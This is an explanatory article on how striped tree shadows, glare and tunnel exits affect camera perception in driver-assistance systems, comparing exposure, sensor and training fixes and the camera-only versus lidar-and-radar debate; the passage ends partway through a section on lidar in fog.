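# How sudden light and shadow disrupt self-driving systems, and how far technical fixes can go

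## How striped sunlight reaches a driving decision

Many new cars can steer within a lane and control their own speed for long stretches of road. Most of the systems that do this depend on a camera behind the windscreen. Software identifies lane lines, vehicles and people in the camera's images and estimates how far away they are, a step engineers call perception.

Perception gets worse in bad light, which takes several forms. Fog and dust scatter light and reduce contrast across the whole image. Glare from the sun or a lamp enters the lens and hides part of the scene. Striped shadow is the pattern of bright and dark bands that a row of trees casts across a road on a clear day. Human drivers hardly notice it, but an automated system may brake, lose the lane or hand control back to the driver, for reasons that can have little in common with why it fails in fog.

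How much a failure matters depends on how much of the driving the car does. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) summarises the scale of automation defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Level 0 is no automation, and Level 1 covers single aids such as adaptive cruise control. At Level 2, usually called driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system lets the driver attend to something else, but only within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and the driver must respond quickly to an alert. Level 4 needs no human attention inside its domain, and the vehicle must park itself if it leaves. Level 5 would drive on any road in any weather.

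Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* states that the feature does not make the car autonomous and needs "a fully attentive driver". On a tree-lined road, such a system may disengage, which means it stops driving and control passes to the person. It may instead brake for a hazard that is not there, which is false braking, often called phantom braking. Or it may make an error without warning, such as drifting, following the wrong line or failing to respond to something real.

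### From the road surface to the pixel

*SoK* (2024), a review of camera security in automated vehicles, divides the path of the light into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. It places sunbeams and shadows in the first layer and notes that they can significantly affect the other three.

The road reflects part of the light that falls on it, and the lens focuses some of that onto the image sensor. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) explains that the sensor's photodiodes cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of coloured filters sits in front of them. Each photodiode collects light for a set time and turns the total into a number. An image signal processor then rebuilds the colours, reduces noise and sharpens the picture. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view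 Fisheye Cameras* (2021) describes the next stage, perception, as including both neural networks and older techniques such as edge detection.

A simple formula describes the number that each pixel delivers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize-at-Capture*, use it for a camera that measures a driver's heart rate from the skin of the face, but it holds for asphalt too:

pixel value ∝ K × L × R × T

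K is the sensitivity of the sensor, L the light falling on the surface, R the fraction of that light the surface reflects, and T the exposure time. The pixel value rises in a straight line until it reaches the largest number the pixel can hold, which is 255 in an 8-bit image, and stays there however bright the surface becomes.

A pixel at its maximum value carries no detail, and no later processing step can restore what was lost. The camera also records only the product of L and R, so a middling value may come from dark asphalt in the sun or white paint in the shade, and a single pixel isn't enough to tell which.

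### Dynamic range and auto-exposure

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers give it in decibels (dB), as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 20 dB and a ratio of a million is 120 dB. According to *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-bit image has a theoretical range of 48 dB, while the scene at a tunnel exit can reach 120 dB. *ISETHDR* (2024), a simulated dataset of driving scenes, cites a pixel design that covers 120 dB in a single exposure. Even with such a sensor, the perception system may not receive the full range, because later processing may compress the image into fewer brightness levels.

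A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image, so auto-exposure shifts that range to match the scene. This control loop sets the exposure time and the gain (the amplification of the signal) from the brightness of recent images. Gain amplifies noise along with the signal, and a longer exposure blurs motion. At 25 metres a second, a car travels 12.5 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure.

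Conventional auto-exposure uses the average brightness of the image, as *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) describes, and chooses one setting for the whole frame. Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* that built-in controllers adjust only after the camera has recorded a large change in brightness, when it has already taken badly exposed images.

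### Saturation, lag and misreading

Striped light can therefore cause an error in three distinct ways, and they call for different repairs.

When a scene's brightness range exceeds what the sensor can capture, some pixels saturate or others are lost in noise at any exposure. The clearest example is a scene with the sun in the frame. Ordinary daylight scenes have a much narrower range. In the simulated road scenes of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), the brightest parts were typically about 500 times as bright as the darkest, or 54 dB. On average, the detector found cars about as well with a single well-chosen exposure as with several exposures combined, but a badly chosen exposure pushed part of the image outside the sensor's range. In scenes like these, the choice of exposure matters more than how wide a range the sensor can capture.

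Exposure lag occurs when a camera's settings still suit the light of a moment ago, so it fails to capture a scene that its sensor could have recorded with the right settings. Gamache and colleagues measured this most clearly at the mouth of a tunnel, where the light rose from 30 lux inside to 80,000 lux outside. They drove a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car through the tunnel at 4.3 metres a second, five times for each exposure method. They slowed the camera to four frames a second so that the car moved as far between frames as a full-size vehicle travelling at 32 metres a second with a camera recording 30 frames a second. With ordinary auto-exposure, almost every pixel saturated at the exit. For about one second, the software found almost no points it could reliably match between consecutive images, and it lost track of the car's position.

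That one-second blind spell may not carry over directly to a real car. At four frames a second, it covers about four frames. If the controller needs the same number of frames on a real car with a camera running at 30 frames a second, the blind spell lasts about 0.13 seconds, or about 4 metres of road at 32 metres a second. The task was also limited to estimating the car's own path, with no lanes or obstacles to detect, and Gamache and colleagues deliberately left out the motion sensors that could bridge such a gap.

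The direction of the change also matters. At the tunnel entrance the light fell more gradually, and none of the exposure methods failed there. *JOCA* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in simulation. A controller based on average brightness often saturated the image when a dark scene turned bright, but after a switch from bright to dark it performed about as well as in constant darkness. On a shaded road, then, exposure lag is riskiest when the car comes out into the sun.

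Wang and colleagues name tree shadows, along with tunnels, as a common cause of over- and underexposure on real roads. They filmed 48 drivers, and a faster exposure controller raised the share of successful heart-rate readings from 24.9% to 57.2%. But their camera pointed at the driver's face, which can pass from sun to shade all at once, while a road-facing camera has a much greater mix of light and shade in view.

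The remaining fault is misreading, in which the software mistakes the edge of a shadow for the edge of a lane line or an object. This can happen even when every pixel is within range and the exposure is right, so a faster exposure controller would not prevent it.

### A tree-lined road in numbers

An example shows how much these faults differ. Its speed, tree spacing, frame rate and surface brightnesses are assumptions. Only the outdoor light level, 80,000 lux, comes from the tunnel measurement.

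A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) past trees that stand 10 metres apart passes one every 0.4 seconds, so the light on it goes through 2.5 cycles of sun and shade each second. A camera that takes 36 frames a second records about 14 frames in each cycle, half of them in the sun if the bands are equally wide. The car moves 69 centimetres between frames.

Suppose sunlight on the road is 10 to 20 times as bright as the shade, a difference of 20 to 26 dB. The shaded asphalt then receives 4,000 to 8,000 lux. White paint might reflect five times as much light as asphalt, which would add 14 dB. The total range from shaded asphalt to sunlit paint would then be 34 to 40 dB. That fits within even the 48 dB of an 8-bit image and takes up a small part of a 120 dB sensor's range. By comparison, the change in lighting alone at the tunnel mouth was about 2,700-fold, or 69 dB.

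The range of brightness is wider when the sun itself is in view. The sun's disc has a brightness of roughly a billion candelas per square metre, while asphalt that receives 80,000 lux and reflects a tenth of it has a brightness of about 2,500 in the same unit. The sun is therefore 112 dB brighter than the sunlit road and 132 to 138 dB brighter than the shaded road, and the second gap is more than a 120 dB sensor can record at once. This is glare, however, which also occurs on roads without trees.

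Exposure lag falls somewhere between. A lag of four frames, as at the tunnel, would spoil more than half of each seven-frame sunny spell. But the step in brightness is more than a hundred times smaller than at the tunnel, and a forward-facing camera sees several bands at once. About five fit in the 50 metres of road ahead, and as one leaves the bottom of the image another enters at the top, so the average brightness, which the controller works from, may barely change. Lag is more plausible where the avenue begins or ends, or where a low sun flashes between the trunks straight into the lens and brightens the whole image 2.5 times a second.

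Gamache and colleagues also drove their rig along a forest route, and the position estimates held up with ordinary auto-exposure. The test was gentle, though, because the car travelled at 2.3 metres a second with the camera at 20 frames a second. It therefore covered 11.5 centimetres between frames, a sixth of the distance in the example.

On these figures, misreading best explains the trouble on a striped road. White paint in the shade reflects only a quarter to a half as much light as bare asphalt in the sun, so no single brightness threshold can separate line from road. Brightness also changes more at the edge of a shadow, by a factor of 10 to 20, than at the edge of the paint, where it changes by a factor of five. Comparing successive frames is of limited help, because over a few seconds a tree's shadow stays in place on the road and moves through the image as a painted line would. Neural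 networks also learn the shape and setting of lane lines from examples, so they do not rely on contrast alone. Measuring how often shadows still fool them requires road tests and benchmarks.

### From a wrong image to the wheel and the brakes

In most automated systems, perception passes its results to a planning module, which chooses a path and a speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering and braking. Yurtsever and colleagues call the spread of errors along this chain a major weakness of the design. They cite a fatal Tesla crash in which, by their account, perception classified a white trailer as sky and the later modules acted on that mistake. In some newer, end-to-end systems, one neural network turns sensor signals directly into steering and pedal commands. These systems have fewer points where errors can pass between modules, but they also lack a separate lane estimate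 that an engineer could check for errors caused by a shadow.

The same bands of shade can cause different driving errors. If perception reports no lane line, or reports one with low confidence, the system may disengage, or it may continue on its last estimate and drift. If perception reports a shadow edge as a lane line with high confidence, the controller steers by it and nothing triggers an alert. The car brakes if perception classifies a dark band as an obstacle, and fails to brake if the software treats an unlit pedestrian as part of the shade. High-confidence errors are a particular problem for a Level 2 driver, who gets no signal to intervene.

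### What carmakers tell owners

Several carmakers list changing light among the limits of their systems. Nissan's 2025 manuals for the Leaf and the Juke both cover Steering Assist, which helps keep the car in its lane. Honda's undated pages *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* and *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* mention tree shadows, as does Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist*. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* is part of a Model 3 manual.

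| Maker and system | Light condition | What the maker says may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Leaf, Steering Assist | Shadows and other sharply contrasting objects on the road | The system "could detect these items as lane markers" |
| Nissan Leaf, Steering Assist | Sudden change in brightness at a tunnel or under a bridge; strong light on the camera | It "may not properly detect lane markers"; drivers should not use it |
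| Nissan Juke, Steering Assist | Strong light entering the camera | The system cancels automatically, and a message may appear |
| Honda, Road Departure Mitigation | Sudden light-dark changes, including tree shadows; shadows parallel to the lane lines | It "may not properly detect lane markings" |
| Honda, Lane Keeping Assist | The same | It may miss the markings and so not keep the car in the middle of the lane |
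| Kia, Lane Keeping Assist | Shadow of trees or barriers on a lane marking | It may not work properly or "may operate unexpectedly" |
| Tesla, Autosteer | Strong shadows on lane markings; direct sunlight | It is "particularly unlikely to operate as intended" |
| Tesla, all self-driving features | A blinded or obstructed camera | A message appears, and the features may not be available |

Nissan's Leaf manual comes close to separating the three faults. It lists shadows among the things the system could mistake for lane markers, which is misreading. Strong light on the camera and sudden changes in brightness have separate entries among the conditions in which drivers should not use the system at all, because doing so could result in "a loss of vehicle control". Honda lists tree shadows twice, once alongside tunnels as a sudden change from light to dark, and once in their own entry as dark shapes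 parallel to the lane lines.

The rows that mention a message or an automatic cancellation concern strong light and blinded or obstructed cameras. The entries on tree shadows mention neither. Going by these entries, an owner should expect the car to make mistakes on a road striped with shadows, possibly without warning. Older Mercedes-Benz manuals are equally vague about what the car will do. One lists "highly variable shade conditions" on the road among the difficulties for lane detection. Another lists strong shadows and greatly varying light among the limits of Active Steering Assist, and doesn't guarantee that the system will stay active or keep the car in its lane in those conditions.

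These documents offer weaker evidence linking shadows to false braking than to lost lanes. Tesla warns that its cruise control may slow the car for vehicles or objects that "do not exist" and may cancel unexpectedly, but it does not name shadows as a cause of either. CarsGuide has reported owners' complaints of phantom braking in a tunnel, for which a change of light is a possible but unproven explanation. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* describes the most vivid example of disengagement, a viral clip in which a Tesla's self-driving mode fails on a sunny day and the driver takes over. The article attributes the failure to low sun, so the clip is anecdotal evidence about glare rather than shadow.

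Manuals list what a manufacturer thinks could go wrong, partly to limit its liability, but not how often it does. Some interruptions are evidently routine. In a 2026 service bulletin posted online by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a manufacturer tells technicians that "driver assistance systems unavailable" messages lasting a few seconds are "expected and normal". They can appear during driving, and the manufacturer attributes them to system limitations and "environmental effects", without specifying which. Technicians need not open a case for them.

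## The case for better cameras and better-trained software

Tesla, the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone, treats trouble in difficult light as a reason to improve its cameras and software rather than add other kinds of sensor. In April 2025, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had bet on "a pure AI solution with cameras", while the robotaxi company Waymo had chosen "an expensive sensor suite", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He guessed that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car.

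In a social media post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Engineers also design roads for sight. Radar cannot read the colours and patterns of lane paint, signs and traffic lights, so a self-driving car has to interpret camera images well whatever other sensors it has.

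In the same post, Musk defended Tesla's decision to stop using radar by saying that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the strength of useful information relative to random error. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software must choose between them, and if it chooses wrongly, the car either brakes for no reason or misses a hazard.

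In theory, a second sensor should not make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera and a radar measure the distance to the same car with independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂. If the software gives more weight to the more accurate sensor, the error σ of the combined estimate follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

If one sensor has an error of 2 metres and the other has an error of 1 metre, the combined error is 0.9 metres, which is better than either sensor alone. But the formula assumes that both sensors measured the same object. A radar echo from a bridge above the road contains no information about the lane beneath it, so including it makes the estimate worse. Musk's claim is therefore plausible for a system that often matches echoes to the wrong objects, but that doesn't mean radar adds noise in general.

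Tesla's other main argument is the size of its fleet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, quotes a Tesla post saying that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day. Tesla concludes in the post that Full Self-Driving (FSD) can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", and NHTSA asked the company whether this matches how FSD has performed in testing or use.

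A large fleet records more rare scenes, but engineers or software still have to find them. When a car swerves at a shadow and the driver takes over, the takeover marks the moment for engineers. If the car follows a shadow's edge for a second and drifts slightly, and the driver doesn't react, nothing distinguishes the recording from millions of others.

### What each fix is for

Engineers can change what the camera records, how it sets its exposure, or how the software interprets the image. These changes address different faults.

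| Fix | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shade, wiper or darkening window | Saturation when the sun is in view | Hides or dims part of the scene |
| Several exposures merged into one image | Saturation, and some exposure lag | Ghosting when the car or an object moves |
| Pixels with two sensitivities | Saturation, and some exposure lag | Lower resolution and a dearer sensor |
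| Exposure control trained for detection | Exposure lag and badly chosen exposure | Joint training with the detector; still one exposure per frame |
| Event camera | Saturation and exposure lag | No direct measure of brightness; little labelled data |
| Training on shadowed or synthetic scenes | Misreading | Labelled examples; simulation may differ from real roads |

Of these fixes, only better training directly addresses misreading, the most likely fault on a road striped with shadow. The others mainly help with glare, tunnels and the points where a tree-lined avenue begins or ends.

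### Shades and wider-range sensors

The simplest remedy for glare is to block the sun. Low evening sun in Boston hid the colours of traffic lights from NuTonomy's test cars, according to Xconomy's *Self-Driving Cars in Boston Blinded by Solar Glare at Traffic Lights*. In response, the company added glare shields, changed camera exposures and collected more low-light images for its software. The cars treated every signal as red until the software confirmed a green, and a safety driver took over if waiting was risky.

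*Methods and systems for controlling extent of light*, a Waymo patent (Hermalyn, Wendel and Dittmer, 2020), proposes shading the camera with a wiper blade that stops between it and the sun, or with a window that darkens electrically. The system would act when image quality falls, or earlier, by predicting the sun's position when the car reaches a given place. The blade could also move across the view in small steps while the camera records, so that at least one image shows the traffic light with the sun covered. The patent does not show that any car uses the device, and the device would have nothing to block in striped shadow, because the bright area is the road itself.

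High-dynamic-range sensors record bright and dark areas together. One common type takes several exposures in quick succession and merges them. Where sunlit paint saturates the long exposure, the merged image uses the short one. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) reports a dynamic range of up to 140 dB for such sensors, compared with 60 to 70 dB for a conventional sensor in a single exposure.

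Some cameras combine several exposures into one image, but the exposures start at different times or last for different lengths. If two of them start 10 milliseconds apart, a car at 25 metres a second moves 25 centimetres in between, and nearby objects can appear smeared or doubled. Another design splits each pixel into a more sensitive and a less sensitive part, which can record at the same moment. This reduces the light-gathering area, which lowers the resolution, and makes the sensor more expensive. Both designs also need a lens that scatters very little light, because stray light tends to degrade a high-dynamic-range camera's image more than electronic noise does.

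Even 140 dB is not always enough, as a view towards the sun past large objects that cast shadows can reach 180 dB, Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*. They also argue that merging exposures loses information because its designers optimised it for human viewers. Their system keeps the exposures separate, and the detector relies on different ones in different areas of the image. At a tunnel mouth, it used mainly the shortest exposure for the scene outside and the longer ones for the interior. The system scored 2.7 points higher than conventional merging on mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

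More recent designs try to capture the whole range of brightness in one shot. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) use a modulo sensor, whose pixels restart from zero when full. If the limit is 256, a true value of 600 is recorded as 88, and software must work out that the pixel wrapped round twice. They report detection comparable to that with high-dynamic-range images. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) instead gives each block of the image its own exposure time. That could suit a road with both sun and shade, if the joins between blocks don't create false edges.

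### Exposure control trained for the detector

Onzon, Mannan and Heide took a cheaper approach, pairing an ordinary sensor with a better exposure controller. The controller is a neural network that learns which exposure helps an object detector most, rather than aiming for a certain average brightness.

The network receives 59 brightness histograms, one for the whole image and the rest for smaller areas, along with features the detector has already computed. It uses these to predict how much to lengthen or shorten the next exposure, by up to a factor of ten. The training data were 1,600 pairs of successive high-dynamic-range images. For each pair, the software simulated a badly exposed first image, used the network's correction to simulate the second, and ran the detector on the second image. Training then adjusted both the detector and the exposure network to reduce the detector's errors.

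For the road test, Onzon and colleagues mounted two cameras side by side behind a windscreen, one with the learned controller and one with a controller based on average brightness. They drove the same daytime route through European cities, motorways and several tunnels on two successive days, and swapped the cameras' roles on the second. Human annotators labelled 3,140 frames from each system. The learned controller scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 32.37, against 28.80 for the average-brightness controller. It scored 58.90 against 54.20 for cars and vans, and 22.53 against 20.17 for people.

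That gain of 3.6 points is smaller than the paper's headline figure of more than six, which comes from simulations with a tenfold exposure error. With an error of 1.5 times, the simulated gain was about three points. Further training on the driving dataset helped more, raising the detector's score from 18.94 to 31.10 in the same 1.5-times test with the ordinary controller. The experiment therefore supports better training at least as strongly as better exposure control. The paper did not measure lane detection or report results for shadowed roads.

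The learned controller also retains some exposure lag because the live system smooths its output by applying only a tenth of each predicted change, on a logarithmic scale. Even if every prediction is correct, getting halfway to a new setting takes about seven frames, as long as a whole sunny spell on the tree-lined road described earlier. Development has continued, and a patent application for the method, Onzon, Heide and Mannan (2026), *Method and system for determining auto-exposure for high-dynamic range object detection*, lists a subsidiary of the self-driving company Torc as its owner.

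Other recent work attacks the lag directly. The exposure controller that Wang and colleagues built for their driver-facing camera works in cycles of three frames. It takes one frame with a short exposure and one with a longer exposure, and fits a straight line through the brightness of the face in each:

brightness = k × exposure time + b

It then solves the equation for the exposure that should give the third frame a brightness of 140 out of 255. For example, if 8 milliseconds gives a brightness of 60 and 18 milliseconds gives 130, k is 7 and b is 4, so the third exposure should last 19.4 milliseconds. Only one frame in three has the chosen exposure. At 45 frames a second, each three-frame cycle takes 67 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres a second travels 1.7 metres.

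Gamache and colleagues use a camera that cycles continuously through a short, a medium and a long exposure, so it doesn't have to wait for auto-exposure to correct itself. The short exposure is set so that only about 1% of pixels approach saturation, and the long one so that only about 1% approach black. When the test car left the tunnel, the cycle already included an exposure closer to what daylight needed. The software used the images without merging them, and the error in the car's estimated position was 78% lower than with ordinary auto-exposure. The method does not yet run in real time. The gain may be smaller in ordinary conditions, since Gamache and colleagues cite a field benchmark, *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025), as evidence that standard auto-exposure remains a strong choice for position tracking.

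### Event cameras

An event camera does away with exposure time altogether. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness I has changed by more than a set threshold C on a logarithmic scale:

|log I(now) − log I(at last event)| > C

Event cameras measure changes in brightness on a logarithmic scale, so a 20% change triggers an event in deep shade as readily as in full sun. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that these cameras have a dynamic range of 120 to 140 dB and a time resolution of 1 to 10 microseconds. A conventional camera takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to refresh its image.

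Each pixel in an event camera records only changes in brightness, so software cannot read a surface's actual brightness directly. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, therefore combined an event camera with an ordinary one that takes 20 frames a second. At that rate, a car at 25 metres a second travels 1.25 metres between frames. The ordinary images supply detail, and the events let the detector update its results between frames. *Beyond conventional vision* (2025) applies a similar combination to traffic at night and in tunnels.

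Striped shadow is a harder case for an event camera. Suppose its pixels send an event for every 20% rise in brightness. In the tree-lined example, paint is five times as bright as the asphalt beside it, so an edge of the lane line triggers about nine events as it crosses a pixel. A shadow's edge, where brightness changes by a factor of 10 to 20, triggers 13 to 16. The camera would record both edges without saturation or lag, but the shadow would produce the stronger signal.

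Flicker causes a related problem. In *Geometric-Photometric Event-based 3D Gaussian Ray Tracing* (2025), flickering lamps triggered many events away from the edges of objects and spoiled the reconstruction of the scene. A lorry passing in and out of tree shade could have a similar effect, because its whole side brightens and darkens. The signal also depends on motion, as *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) notes, so in steady light a stationary car may get few events from a person standing still. Developers also have few labelled recordings from real roads, as *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) points out, and often use simulated ones instead.

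### Training on shadows

The remedy for misreading is to train the software to tell shadows from lane lines. Engineers can collect real images of shaded roads and label the lines by hand, or they can generate scenes in a simulator. The simulator already has the position of every line, so these images don't need hand labeling. Engineers can also vary the height of the sun and the spacing of the trees while keeping the road the same. Training on images of the same road under different shadows should teach a network to ignore the shadows when it locates the lane.

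A network trained in a simulator may learn features that real roads lack. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* examines this problem for event cameras in the CARLA driving simulator. Simulated shadows raise a similar concern because their edges may be sharper or more regular than those of shadows cast by real leaves.

Tesla uses simulation for testing too. A Tesla speaker on the April 2025 call said that the company's test cars in Austin could go many days without an intervention, which made it hard to tell whether a software change had helped. Tesla was therefore building simulations that include video generated by neural networks. Engineers can generate as many tree-lined roads as they want, but the tests are reliable only to the extent that the video resembles what a camera would have recorded.

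### Tesla's direct photon counting

On the same call, an analyst from Wells Fargo asked how cameras alone would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind Tesla's cameras, because the company uses "direct photon count". By his account, the image signal processor washes out a picture of the sun and adds noise, so Tesla's software bypasses it and works directly from the sensor's readings. He said this lets a car "drive pretty much straight at the sun". He claimed only that the system could see in fog as well as people, or probably slightly better.

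Raw sensor data contain more information than a finished picture. In an example that Onzon, Mannan and Heide give for a high-dynamic-range camera, processing shrinks the range from 120 dB to 42 dB. Skipping the processing can preserve differences within very bright areas that would look uniformly white on a screen.

Software cannot undo saturation at the sensor. Suppose a patch of asphalt gives a raw reading of 100 and the lane line beside it 500. Sunlight scattered in the lens then adds 1,000 to both, so they read 1,100 and 1,500. The ratio between them has fallen from 5 to about 1.4, but software can still find the line in the raw data, even if the processed picture shows only white. But if the pixels can hold no more than 1,000, both readings are 1,000 and the line can't be distinguished from the asphalt. A neural network could guess where the line runs from the surrounding road, but Onzon,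 Mannan and Heide warn against relying on invented detail in systems that must measure the real world. For striped shadow, raw data may make little difference, because on the earlier figures the brightness range already fits within an ordinary 8-bit image.

The public evidence consists largely of company statements and pictures. On 9 May 2026, Musk posted two versions of a scene, one washed out by glare and the other clear enough to show cars and lane markings. He called the clear one a "photon count reconstruction", according to the technology site Kocpc. The images show that Tesla's software can extract detail hidden in the ordinary picture, but they don't show how far away it can detect a pedestrian against the sun, or how often it fails.

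The benefit may also depend on the age of the car. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026), an admiring fan-site account, notes that some owners of cars with the older Hardware 3 still report trouble when the sun shines directly into the lens. Musk had acknowledged in April that the computers and cameras in those cars, built from early 2019 to early 2023, are not good enough for unsupervised driving, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

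Tesla has given NHTSA more detail in private. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns a 22 July 2025 presentation on direct photon counting that included data from low-visibility situations. The company asked the agency to keep the marked material secret because its release would help competitors.

A year later, in a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to what extent the technique reduces or eliminates problems such as glare, which hardware and software versions use it, and how it had performed in tests. The letter was part of an investigation into FSD in poor visibility. For each crash under investigation, the agency asked whether the car had the feature and whether, in Tesla's assessment, it would have improved detection and the system's response. It also requested maximum detection distances in glare and direct sunlight, which would test Musk's claim far better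 than a pair of pictures. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

### Whether human eyesight settles the matter

Jalopnik raises the main objection by asking why a carmaker would refuse a sensor that perceives better than people can. Human drivers prove that sight is enough for human-level driving when a human brain interprets it, but not that today's cameras and neural networks are enough. People also drive badly when they cannot see, and Musk himself is aiming for better than human-level driving. On the April 2025 call, he said that autonomous driving had to be "meaningfully safer" than a person at the wheel.

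Defenders of the camera-only approach can reply that cameras need not be limited to human performance. Onzon, Mannan and Heide report that in very bright conditions the eye can distinguish a brightness range of only about 60 dB at once, less than half the decibel figure for the best automotive sensors. A camera system can also cover several directions at the same time and does not get tired. They can also argue that a cheaper system can be installed in more cars.

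The case for better cameras and software is strongest for striped shadows. People drive under trees easily, which shows that the image contains what a driver needs, and radar would not help the car find lane markings. The case is weaker for direct glare, because the lens and sensor may lose the information before any software receives it. Fog is the hardest condition for cameras because much of the light from a distant object never reaches the lens, and even Musk claimed only a slight advantage over people in fog.

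Tesla also cites its robotaxis' road record as support for using vision alone. In July 2026, its head of self-driving software said that they had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a major accident, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). Musk estimates that an average person drives 10,000 miles a year, so this equals about 38 years of one person's driving. Many people drive that long without a serious crash, and the total does not show how many of the miles were driven into a low sun or under trees.

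## The case for adding lidar, radar or thermal cameras

Waymo draws the opposite lesson from its own, much larger, driverless mileage. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a mix of sensor types "indispensable". Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does so with radio waves. The idea is that the sensors should fail for different reasons. Low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radio waves, so the car still has radar data to use.

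In remarks reported in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued that if a company wants to do far better than human drivers, weak sensing will make its safety stop improving "way too early". He agreed with Tesla that people prove eyes are enough to drive with, and called cameras alone reasonable for a driver-assistance product. Musk also wants to beat human drivers, so the two companies disagree about whether cameras alone can do it.

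### What each sensor measures

Unlike a camera, lidar brings its own light. It fires a short infrared pulse, waits for the echo and works out the distance d from the round-trip time t and the speed of light c:

d = c × t / 2

A lidar pulse reflected from a car 50 metres away returns after 333 billionths of a second. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a 3D cloud of points.

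A tree's shadow doesn't change how far away the road is, so a lidar pulse takes the same time to return whether the asphalt is shaded or sunlit. Lidar therefore still measures a road striped with shadows as a flat surface. If the camera has mistaken a dark band for an obstacle, the lidar points show nothing standing there.

Car radar mostly uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. It measures distance from the delay of the echo and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. That change is 2 × v × f / c, where v is the closing speed, f is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. At 77 gigahertz and 25 metres a second, the change is about 12,800 cycles a second. Sunlight and shade don't affect either measurement.

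A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so a pedestrian can stand out from a cool background without headlights. Low sun interferes with it much less than with an ordinary camera. Planck's law of heat radiation implies that, at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the sun's disc is about 400 times as bright as a road at 27°C. The ratio in visible light is 400,000, based on the figures used earlier for the sunlit road.

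Striped shadows still show up in a thermal image because shaded asphalt is cooler. If the sunny bands are 10 degrees warmer, they give off about 17% more radiation at the wavelength a thermal camera detects. The contrast is far smaller than in visible light, where the sunny bands are 10 to 20 times brighter, but the camera can easily detect it. Ordinary glass also blocks this radiation, so a thermal camera can't be mounted behind the windscreen with the other cameras.

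| Sensor | Striped shadow | Sun in view | Fog | What it reads badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shadow edges can pass for lines or objects | Saturation | Loses contrast | Distance, which software has to estimate |
| Lidar | Range unaffected | More noise, shorter range | Loses range, adds false points | Signal colours, worn paint |
| Radar | Unaffected | Unaffected | Little affected | Paint, colours, fine detail |
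| Thermal camera | Faint warm and cool bands | Much weaker glare | Helps in haze, less in dense fog | Signal colours, most paint and lettering |

On a tree-lined road, the extra sensors are much better at ruling out an imaginary obstacle than at finding the lane. Lane paint has almost no height, so it doesn't show up in lidar's distance readings. Lidar can still detect it by the strength of the reflection, because fresh paint reflects more infrared light than asphalt, but this works less well as the paint wears away. Radar and thermal cameras are even less useful for finding lane paint.

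### Sunlight, fog and false echoes

Sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths as a lidar's laser, and some of it reaches the detector as noise. A filter can block most other wavelengths but not these. The noise is a bigger problem at longer range because doubling the distance to a large surface cuts its laser echo to a quarter, while the sunlight it reflects into the detector stays about the same. A lidar in bright sun therefore loses distant, dark objects first. It works slightly better in shade. If the sun shines directly into the receiver, the lidar may lose the readings in that direction.

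Fog affects lidar and cameras in much the same way, because its droplets scatter near-infrared light about as strongly as visible light. Suppose fog lets through 5% of the light over 50 metres. Light from a car at that distance crosses the fog once to reach a camera, but a laser pulse crosses it twice, so only 0.25% of the normal echo returns. Lidar software can discard early echoes from nearby droplets, which gives it one advantage over cameras, but lidar is still a poor backup in thick fog.

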